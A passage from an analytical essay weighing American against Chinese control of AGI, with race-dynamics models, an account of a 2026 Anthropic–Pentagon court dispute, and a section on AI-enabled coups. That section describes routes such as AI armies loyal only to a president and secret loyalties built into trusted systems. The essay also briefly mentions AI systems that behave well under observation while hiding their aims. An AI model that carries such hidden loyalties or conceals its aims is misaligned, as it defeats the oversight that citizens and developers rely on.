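The party also puts pressure on Chinese people abroad. Aschenbrenner mentions that police in China have taken families in for questioning after a child attended a protest overseas. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million, about $128,000, for information leading to the arrest of each of eight activists living abroad. AI could make such pressure much easier to apply, for example by recognizing faces in footage of a protest in London. But this doesn't require AGI or a lead over other countries. The pressure often works through relatives in China, whom the party could still reach if the United States won the race.

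### What China says about governing AI

China officially opposes much of what its critics fear. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and calls for human control of AI and a larger role for the United Nations. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

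These proposals would suit a country that wanted peaceful cooperation, but they would also suit one that was behind in AI. The initiative condemns technological barriers and exclusive groups while the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips to China. China would give up very little by endorsing equal access now, but it would give up a great deal by doing so if it were ahead.

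The promise not to interfere also has limits. Microsoft reported in 2024 that a group linked to the CCP had used AI-generated material to try to influence Taiwan's presidential election. Beijing does not recognize Taiwan as a country, so it can say that this was not another country's election. It also treats criticism of its policies in Xinjiang as interference in its own affairs, so a rule against interference would protect repression at home.

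Giving the United Nations more power would not necessarily restrain China either. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* notes that Beijing promises to lead reform of global governance but has blocked serious attempts to reform the Security Council. Beijing has also worked to insert party principles into international institutions' documents and to place Chinese officials in senior posts.

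### Would a stronger China want more?

China's past behavior reflects both what it wanted and what it could get. It has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, and it has settled many disputes peacefully. In 2005 the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. This record is evidence of restraint, but Fravel also found that China usually compromised when its rulers faced trouble at home and wanted neighboring countries' help. If AI made the Communist Party secure, it would no longer have that reason to compromise.

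The South China Sea is a less encouraging example. In 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, parts of which several countries claim. China later put missiles on its artificial islands there, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling that much of its claim had no legal basis. China already had the claim when it was weak, and has since become more able to enforce it.

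Greater power would make the CCP more likely to enforce its existing claims, even if it never wanted anything new. It is harder to say whether it would develop new aims. Doshi's history suggests that it would, because he thinks China's ambitions grew whenever its leaders judged that the United States was getting weaker. But a party that nobody could attack or overthrow might have less to fear from foreigners and leave them alone. Even then, the power would outlast any leader's intentions, and the general secretary in 30 years could be quite unlike Xi.

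Delaney suggests in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a superintelligence could act as a safeguard if it refused to help its own country disempower others. This safeguard would not depend on a leader's character, but the CCP would have little reason to build such a system and would regard it as misaligned.

### Is a dictatorship dangerous to its neighbors?

Repression at home does not by itself make a country a threat abroad. Vietnam and Oman are both authoritarian, but few people fear that either will try to dominate the world. Victorian Britain had a parliament and a free press, yet it ruled about a quarter of humanity. Democracies rarely fight one another, but they have fought many wars against other kinds of government. The camps in Xinjiang are therefore good evidence of how the CCP treats people under its control, but much weaker evidence that it wants to control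 other countries.

A repressive government may see free people elsewhere as a danger to itself. Taiwan shows Chinese citizens that a largely Chinese-speaking society can choose its own leaders, and exiles can publish what censors delete. This gives the Chinese Communist Party a domestic reason to act beyond its borders, but that reason applies much more to Taiwan and to Chinese exiles than to countries that few people in China compare with their own.

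It also matters who can restrain China's leader. In a 2012 study of different kinds of autocracy, the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that those in which other civilian officials could hold the leader to account were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts. Personal dictators and military rulers were more likely to. For decades after Mao's death, China mostly belonged to the first group, but Xi has since abolished term limits and removed many of his rivals. If he had an army of machines that obeyed only him, the rest of the leadership would have even less power to stop him from starting a war.

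## Would American control of AGI be better?

Under today's institutions, American control of AGI looks safer than CCP control, because Americans can vote their rulers out, sue them and criticize them in public. But AGI could weaken all these protections, so the difference between the two countries may be much smaller once one of them has AGI.

Supporters of racing often treat American control as obviously better. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had written a justification for this view. For the sake of argument, the author accepted the assumption of Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Altman that AGI would serve the national interest of a great power. But the author, like nearly four in five people, was a citizen of neither China nor the United States, and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under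 each.

### Rulers who can lose

The American presidency has changed parties five times since 2000, while the CCP has ruled China continuously since 1949.

The American system came under unusual strain after Trump lost the 2020 election and tried to stay in office. Judges, including some he had appointed, threw out his side's lawsuits. Georgia's top election official, a Republican, refused his request to "find" 11,780 votes, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes. Trump left office on schedule and won the 2024 election.

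American officials abuse their power too, but they are more likely than Chinese officials to be exposed. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the program to newspapers in 2013. An appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. Someone who leaked a similar program in China would have had no newspaper there to take it to and no court likely to rule against the party.

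The CCP has also interfered more deeply in people's private lives. Under the one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, officials forced many women into abortions and sterilizations. During the pandemic they confined tens of millions of people to their homes, sometimes for weeks.

The United States doesn't do better than China on every measure. Its incarceration rate is several times China's official rate, although the Chinese figure leaves out people awaiting trial and those held in the camps in Xinjiang. China has also grown much faster than India, a democracy. The two countries were about equally poor in the late 1970s, and China is now roughly five times as rich per person. A Chinese person could reasonably ask whether Indian democracy was worth the difference. But South Korea and Taiwan also grew very quickly, first as dictatorships and then as democracies, so fast growth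 did not require the CCP.

Taiwan also helps to separate the effects of CCP rule from those of Chinese culture. Since 1996 its voters have replaced the ruling party in presidential elections three times, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. This is good evidence that the problem is how the CCP rules, not anything about Chinese people. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan is small, spent 50 years as a Japanese colony and has long depended on American protection. Taiwan was a dictatorship for decades before it became a democracy, with much the same culture throughout, so Americans may not be able to rely on their own culture to keep them free.

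### Would a Chinese-led future miss out on moral progress?

Some people who prefer an American lead still think the average person could be fairly well off under a CCP with AGI. A party that felt secure might arrest fewer people for their speech. AI could help planners avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialization, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions. If the population eventually grew into the trillions by settling space, persecuted minorities might make up a tiny share of it, though partly because the party had assimilated them.

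On this view, the main loss under authoritarian control would be the moral improvements that never happened. In 1700 few powerful people anywhere objected to slavery, and almost nobody thought women should vote. People today are probably making equally serious mistakes, perhaps about animals, or about AI systems if those turn out to have feelings. An open society, where people with fringe views can publish, organize and win elections, is more likely to correct them. If the best possible future is far better than a merely pleasant one, missing it could matter more than all the repression.

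One objection to this argument is that open societies spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Europeans came up with scientific racism and fascism, and the CCP's founding doctrine came from Karl Marx, a German living in London. The belief that some people deserve eternal torment also has deep roots in the West. Another objection is that centuries of free debate have not yet done much for farm animals. American farms and slaughterhouses still kill about ten billion a year, most of them chickens.

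AGI could also reduce real disagreement in a free country, even without censorship, if AI systems did most of the thinking and nearly all of them were copies of two or three models.

Most of the movements that widened people's moral concern over the last three centuries grew where their supporters could organize against the government.

Openness is a good reason to expect a large difference between the United States and China, provided Americans can still argue and change course after AGI arrives.

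### Could a few people seize power in America?

American democracy, like a dictatorship, depends on the cooperation of many people who can refuse it. In his January essay, Amodei warns that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop armies and spy agencies from turning on their own citizens. He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

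In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three routes to a takeover. A president could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obeyed only the president. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else trusted. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

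AGI could weaken most of the protections that have worked in the United States so far:

| Protection | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who refuse | Pence in January 2021 | Obedient machines could do the officials' work |
| People who leak secrets | Snowden in 2013 | AI analysts might never leak anything |
| Courts | The 2020 election lawsuits | Judges rely on other people to enforce their rulings, and those people could lose their power |
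| Elections | Trump's defeat in 2020 | A loser with an obedient army could stay in office |
| Workers and taxpayers | General strikes | A government could get its wealth from machines |

Someone plotting a coup in Washington would still have to get past these protections, probably before AI had weakened all of them. The CCP would not need a coup, because it already rules without elections or independent courts. So permanent dictatorship seems much less likely under American control of AGI than under Chinese control.

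Permanent dictatorship could still be likely in the long run if the United States controlled AGI. If a democracy with AGI had a 1% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship that nobody could remove, the chance that this had happened would pass 50% after 69 years and 99% after 459. A democracy could avoid this only by making the yearly risk fall over time, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and letting several independent bodies inspect them.

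People plotting to seize power with AGI might also work for a company. American AGI would probably belong at first to the firm that built it. Until the government took over or imposed strict rules, "American control" could mean control by a few unelected executives.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished the American AI company Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on military use of its model, Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The agencies' terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly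 see how the military used Claude.

In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

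In his essay, Amodei gives the example of recording every conversation in public places, which the government could probably do without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could use them to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. A government whose only promise was to obey the law could therefore still do much of what people fear from the CCP.

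On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

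Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on supply chain risks. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

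A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under another law. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

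The outcome was unsurprising. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported in May that Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, thought AI's unpredictability might be reason enough for the label. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive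 in three major cases since 2018.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, reasonably objects that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The president is also elected by the public, unlike Amodei. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick any supplier, and did not require it to buy Claude. She objected to the government punishing Anthropic.

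The dispute shows that the government would not accept a written promise against mass surveillance and was willing to use national security powers against a company that insisted on one, though it doesn't show that the government planned such surveillance. Even Anthropic, one of the main advocates of an American lead, did not trust the American government with two uses of its own model.

Anthropic published its objections, sued the president's administration and won in one of two courts. A company in China would have had far less chance of resisting. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities stopped his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. Ant had no realistic hope that a Chinese court would overrule the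 authorities.

However, courts may be too slow or too deferential to control a government with AGI. Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, about as long as the American lead over China. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision during the appeal, partly because it did not want to manage military purchases during "an active military conflict". A president who described the race to AGI as a national emergency could expect similar deference. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal may not prevent much.

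### Does it matter who is president?

Much of the disagreement about American control is about Trump. Some people would have trusted earlier administrations with AGI, if only because large bureaucracies tend to carry on as before, but do not trust Trump's. Others reply that presidents are temporary and that nobody should judge a country by one of them.

Organizations that rate democracies see a decline in American democracy that began before Trump took office, but they still put the United States in a different category from China. The Economist Intelligence Unit moved the United States from "full democracy" to "flawed democracy" in its index for 2016, mainly because Americans had been losing trust in their government for years. It classes China as authoritarian. Freedom House lowered its rating of the United States during the 2010s but continued to classify it as free, while it classifies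 China as not free.

Trump could still be president when AGI arrives, which makes it harder to leave him out of a comparison between American and Chinese control. His term ends in January 2029, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one to two years away, although it could take considerably longer. If the shorter estimate is right, later presidents might inherit whatever arrangements Trump's administration made.

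Congress and the courts can still limit what a president does. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill in Congress would prohibit the government from labeling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That would be a useful protection, but only if Congress passed the bill and the executive obeyed it.

China's future also depends on who is in charge. Xi is 73, and his successor could be more liberal or more brutal. Only a small circle in Beijing will choose that successor, whereas Americans know when and how they can next replace their president.

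### What would the rest of the world get?

An Indonesian cannot vote in the United States or China, and so benefits from American elections only indirectly. How each country would treat foreigners matters more to people outside both.

China has fought fewer wars than the United States in recent decades. Panickssery writes in *China Derangement Syndrome* that fears of China using AI to overthrow Western governments are unfounded. The essay adds that some Americans seem to want an AI lead that would let the United States overthrow the Chinese government. An earlier forum exchange, *About the US vs. China argument*, raises the question of whether China intervenes less because it is more peaceful or only because it is weaker.

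The United States has held a somewhat similar advantage once, from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used two of them on Japan, but it did not use its monopoly to conquer the world, and it gave the Philippines independence in 1946. This is moderately encouraging, but the Americans had few bombs at first and faced an enormous Soviet army in Europe, so they were far less dominant than a country with AGI might be. In the 1950s, the CIA also helped overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala.

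Americans tend to believe that democracy is right for everybody, while the CCP usually says that each country should choose its own system. A dominant United States might therefore interfere more in other countries' politics than a dominant China would. That could be good for people living under a dictator, if it worked. The invasion of Iraq removed a dictator, but the war that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

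Gallup's polling around the world has found that more people disapprove than approve of American leadership, and the same is true of Chinese leadership. Respondents are thinking of current leaders and policies, not of AGI, but the results are still a problem for the claim that American control would be better for the world as a whole. America's allies also have reason to doubt it. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

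The comparison also depends on who would share in the wealth from AGI, which could make its owners extraordinarily rich while making most people's labor worth little. The United States is already very rich but has a weaker safety net than most other rich democracies, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the country's main foreign aid agency. But in a 2016 comparison of 24 countries, the Charities Aid Foundation found that Americans gave the largest share of GDP to charity, at 1.44%, and the Chinese the smallest, at 0.03%. The Chinese were much poorer, though, and their government restricts charities, so this is weak evidence of what China would do with the wealth from AGI.

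The CCP has an official goal of "common prosperity" and has shown that it can rein in billionaires, which could make it easier to spread the wealth from AGI. But Xi warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that breeds laziness, and China's welfare state is rather thin for a country that calls itself socialist. American voters could demand a larger share from their government, as long as elections still mattered. People in other countries would depend on the goodwill of whoever won.

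### Limits on democracies and a coalition

Amodei would address the danger within democracies by limiting what they may do with AI. He would let them use it for national defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He finds it harder to draw the line for autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He wants strict safeguards on these, possibly including oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

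He also supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and wants the worst uses of AI to count as crimes against humanity. He suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

These limits would answer much of the objection to American control, but the United States has not adopted them. Within weeks of the essay's publication, the government punished Amodei's own company for insisting on two fairly narrow ones.

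Amodei would also prefer a coalition of democracies to have the lead. If several governments had to agree before anyone could use AGI for certain purposes, one bad election would do less damage. If each of five members had a 20% chance of falling to a would-be dictator, and these risks were independent, the chance that all five fell would be about one in 3,000. The risks wouldn't be fully independent, because the same propaganda or economic crisis could hit every member, but the coalition would still be safer than any one country.

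A coalition to share AGI works only if America's allies have real control. If the data centers were all in the United States, an American president could ignore the other members. The allies have some leverage for now, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips. The allies would have to bargain for a share of control while the United States still needed them. Unless the coalition let them join, Brazil and Indonesia might have no more say than they would under American control alone.

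### How large is the difference?

The size of the difference depends mainly on how likely American control is to end in dictatorship and how bad a dictatorship with AGI would be. The numbers below are invented. They are based on a 95% chance that Chinese control would end in lasting dictatorship, with lasting democracy valued at 100 and loss of control at 0.

| Chance of dictatorship under American control | Value of a dictatorship | Value of American control | Value of Chinese control | Chinese as a share of American |
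|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 72 | 10 | 14% |
| 30% | 40 | 82 | 43 | 52% |
| 60% | 40 | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| 30% | 85 | 96 | 86 | 90% |
| 60% | 85 | 91 | 86 | 94% |

Someone who thinks even a pleasant dictatorship would lack nearly everything worth having might choose 5, while someone who cares mostly about health, comfort and safety might choose 85. In these examples, that choice affects the result much more than doubling the chance of an American dictatorship does. Two people could therefore agree completely about Trump, Xi and the courts and still disagree about how bad a Chinese win would be.

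The table also treats American and Chinese dictatorships as equally bad. An American one could be milder if the new ruler left existing freedoms mostly alone, or worse if a coup left one person in charge without even a party to answer to.

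## How bad must a Chinese win be to justify the risks of racing?

If racing makes an American win somewhat more likely but doubles the risk of losing control of AI, racing is worthwhile only if a safe Chinese-led future would be less than about half as good as a safe American-led one. That threshold depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. If racing added slightly more, holding back would be better even for someone who thought a Chinese-led future worthless.

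Let v be the value of a safe future led by the CCP, on a scale where a safe future led by the United States is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0. In the invented comparisons of American and Chinese control above, v ranged from 0.14 to 0.94.

### Why fear of losing leads to shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

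A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, meaning a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. For someone who cares only about what is good for the world, e is 1 − v.

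Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. To overtake, the follower has to be at least 0.3 less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety is 0.6, the follower would have to drop to 0.3, so winning would be worth only 0.3 to it. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower values letting the leader win at half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try to overtake.

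If the enmity is 1 instead, letting the leader win is worth nothing to the follower, so the follower will take almost any risk to get ahead. To stay out of reach, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. If the lead could be anything from 0 to 1, with small leads more likely than large ones, the average risk would rise from 42% to 67%.

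The follower's enmity matters too. The United States is ahead today, so how much American developers would have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead depends partly on how much Beijing fears an American win. Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a pledge by AI companies to give away much of any enormous profits they make. If the winner gave half its prize to causes that every competitor valued as highly as winning, enmity would in effect fall by half. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits could have a similar effect if Beijing believed it.

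These models describe what each team wants for itself. A government that cared only about its own power could have an enmity close to 1 even if v were also close to 1, and would then take large risks to prevent an outcome that was hardly worse for the world.

### When would a country rather pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −C to both sides, and C can be larger than 1, so even total defeat (W = 1) can be much better than catastrophe. On the scale used here, the value of a rival's safe win is v = 1 − W/(1 + C). If W is 1 and C is 9, a rival's win is still 90% as good as one's own.

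Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. A state can pause and still win, so "pausing" here is closer to developing AI slowly and with complete safety. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. An earlier survey found an estimated risk of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome. Neither survey covered a race between two governments, so the 15% is a rough guess.

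They find four possible "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so bad that neither gains by racing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader will probably win anyway, and the follower hopes to overtake by cutting corners |
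| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's win more than the added risk of catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two states are close in capability. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two equally capable states competing for a prize that the winner keeps entirely both race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when C is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, they are in the Trust world. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause worthwhile. More uncertainty about who would win also makes pausing more attractive.

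In terms of v, a joint pause becomes stable in this example once each side thinks the other's win would be at least 61% as good as its own. Above 90%, each would pause even if the other raced. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

In both models, the two sides face the same danger if they take the same precautions. The models produce dangerous races without assuming that either side is careless. Two equally careful governments could end up racing just because each thought the other's victory would be terrible.

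A model can also make defeat look too bad. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study whether two powers would keep to an AI agreement backed by tamper-resistant devices on their chips. In their model, losing a race is exactly as bad as catastrophe. They criticize this assumption themselves, because a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

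Aarne and Petrie point out that a country could be more tempted to break an agreement not to race if it thought losing would be less bad. In their main example, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country would then break the agreement only if it thought doing so would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. If losing were worth 0.3, that figure would drop to 68%.

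So the effect of v depends on what would happen without a race. If holding back might let China win, a higher v favors holding back. But if an agreement would prevent anyone from winning, a higher v can make that agreement harder to keep.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if the United States holds back, it has a 70% chance of reaching AGI first, and the risk of losing control is 10% whoever wins. If it races, its chance of being first rises to 90%, but the risk of losing control rises to 20%.

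| Outcome | Restraint | Racing | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe American-led future | 63% | 72% | +9 |
| Safe Chinese-led future | 27% | 8% | −19 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 20% | +10 |

Restraint is worth 0.63 + 0.27v and racing is worth 0.72 + 0.08v, so racing is better only if v is below 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. Racing makes a safe Chinese-led future 19 percentage points less likely, but it makes a safe American-led future only 9 points more likely and loss of control 10 points more likely.

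The case for racing is stronger if China is less careful than the United States. Suppose a Chinese program has a 30% chance of losing control if the United States holds back and a 40% chance if the United States races, while the American figures stay the same. Restraint is then worth 0.63 + 0.21v, racing is worth 0.72 + 0.06v, and the threshold rises to 0.60. Someone who puts v at 0.5 would now favor racing, but would have opposed it when both countries were equally careful.

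In this example, though, Chinese carelessness isn't enough by itself to justify racing. If v is 1, meaning both governments would use AGI equally well, racing is worth 0.78 and restraint 0.84. Racing prevents some Chinese accidents but makes American ones more likely, and the overall risk rises from 16% to 22%. Carelessness alone would justify racing only if the Chinese program had more than a 60% chance of losing control even if the United States held back. It was enough in an earlier example only because that example assumed racing guaranteed an American win.

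Racing looks worse if the two governments could agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, which might not be possible. If such an agreement cut the risk to 3% and left the United States with the same 70% chance of being first, it would be worth 0.68 + 0.29v. The threshold for preferring the original race would then fall to about 0.19.

The threshold also depends on how dangerous racing is. This table keeps the original restraint option and assumes that racing still gives the United States a 90% chance of winning, with the same risk whoever wins:

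| v | Highest risk of losing control at which racing is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0 | 30% |

Two people who both put v at 0.5 could therefore disagree about racing because one thinks it would raise the risk to 15% and the other thinks 30%. Even if v is zero, racing isn't justified when it would raise the risk above 30%, because it would then make a safe American-led future less likely than restraint would.

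### How much of the stakes is about control?

Suppose an American win carries a 10% risk of losing control, a Chinese win carries a 30% risk, and v is 0.5. The American win is then worth 0.90 and the Chinese win 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, a difference of 0.55.

If China were as careful as the United States, its win would be worth 0.45, leaving a difference of 0.45. If China were careless but v were 1, its win would be worth 0.70, leaving a difference of 0.20. The two differences add up to 0.65, more than the original 0.55.

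The two figures overlap because a Chinese program that loses control of its AI can't also leave the CCP in charge. The careless program loses control 20 percentage points more often than the careful one. In those cases, the harm from an accident replaces the harm from party rule, so adding the two figures counts 0.10 twice.

So there is no single correct answer to how much of the stakes is about control. Making China careful removes 0.10 of the 0.55, which leaves 82% for control. Making v equal to 1 removes 0.35, which suggests that control accounts for only 64%. Splitting the overlap evenly would give 73%, but an even split is arbitrary.

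The division also applies only to the stakes of the race, not to whether racing is justified, because an American win can be much better than a Chinese one and still not be worth the extra risk needed to make it more likely.

### Could a Chinese win be worse than losing control?

Some people might think v is below zero, meaning they would rather lose control of AI than have the CCP control it safely. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of their model.

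A negative v reverses the effect of carelessness. A win by a more careful China is now worse, because China is more likely to keep control of its AI. If v is −0.5, a Chinese win with a 30% risk of losing control is worth −0.35, but one with a 10% risk is worth −0.45. Someone who believed this should hope that Chinese safety research fails. In the worked example, they would also accept up to a 42% risk of losing control in order to race.

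Amodei evidently doesn't think this way, since he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. In a 2025 LessWrong thread, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one commenter considers the fear of enslavement by the CCP legitimate, because enormous suffering would be much worse than extinction. But they don't expect American control to be good either, especially under the current administration. If an American-led future might also be that bad, it is worth less, which weakens the case for racing.

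In *Alignment to Evil*, the blogger Tetraspace considers whether to prefer the end of the world to the risk that an authoritarian will use superintelligence to create a dystopia. Tetraspace finds the idea far-fetched and too much like deciding the fates of many other people.

Most people in China today seem to think their lives are worth living, which is fairly good evidence that v isn't negative if loss of control means extinction. The party could become crueler once it no longer needed its people's work or obedience, but it would have to become far crueler to make v negative. If loss of control only meant that AI systems took charge and left people in comfort, v could be negative without any new cruelty.

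### Are the two premises really independent?

In the calculations so far, the party's authoritarianism is unrelated to its attitude to AI risk, but a need for control could affect both. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told Patel in May 2025 that the party wants "brakes" on AI because it fears for its power. He thinks the party worries that someone abroad, in China or even inside the party will use AI to take over. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees cybersecurity, said at Davos that China should invest in AI but not go all out without knowing what the brakes are.

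Shih expects the party to put people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system in an emergency. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company does. If he is right, the qualities that make v low might also make China more careful.

However, the emergency Shih describes is a system that spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors can remove it. Anyone watching would notice that. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that behave well under observation and hide their aims, and being able to shut a system down doesn't help if nobody knows when to do it. Shih also says that the party is enthusiastic about AI and will spend heavily on it.

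But local officials who hide bad news from Beijing might also hide signs that an AI system is dangerous. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suspects that censorship and state control of the media would similarly hide warning signs and reckless behavior in AI development. Another replies that the leading laboratories publish little in any country.

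Tetraspace argues that a ruler who fires people for bringing bad news about alignment will never solve it, but also gives a counterexample. Stalin harmed Soviet farming by backing Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, but he also employed the physicists who built him an atomic bomb. Even people who dislike a dictator might work hard on his AI, for fear that someone less competent would replace them and get everyone killed.

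A nuclear explosion is hard to fake, but Lysenko could make excuses for bad harvests for years. Alignment may be more like farming, because a dangerous system could pass every test its developers know how to run. Democracies ignore bad news too. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and seven astronauts died. But a public commission exposed the mistake within months. The party's need for control probably helps it stop dangers it can see, but makes it worse at finding hidden ones.

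Some of the extra risk in a Chinese win may have little to do with the party. In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (2025), Oscar Delaney expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover, partly because fewer people in China understand the danger deeply. But Delaney also points out that if China took the lead, it would probably be by a small margin, with both countries racing recklessly. The danger would then come largely from the closeness of the race, and the American program would be less safe too. On the other hand, if the Chinese government had merged its developers into one project, they would have less reason to race one another.

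A link between the premises changes the stakes. Suppose someone thinks v is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the risk in a Chinese win is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The averages are 0.5 and 30%, as before, and an American win is still worth 0.90:

| How the premises are linked | Average value of a Chinese win | Advantage of an American win |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A harsher party is more careful | 0.29 | 0.61 |
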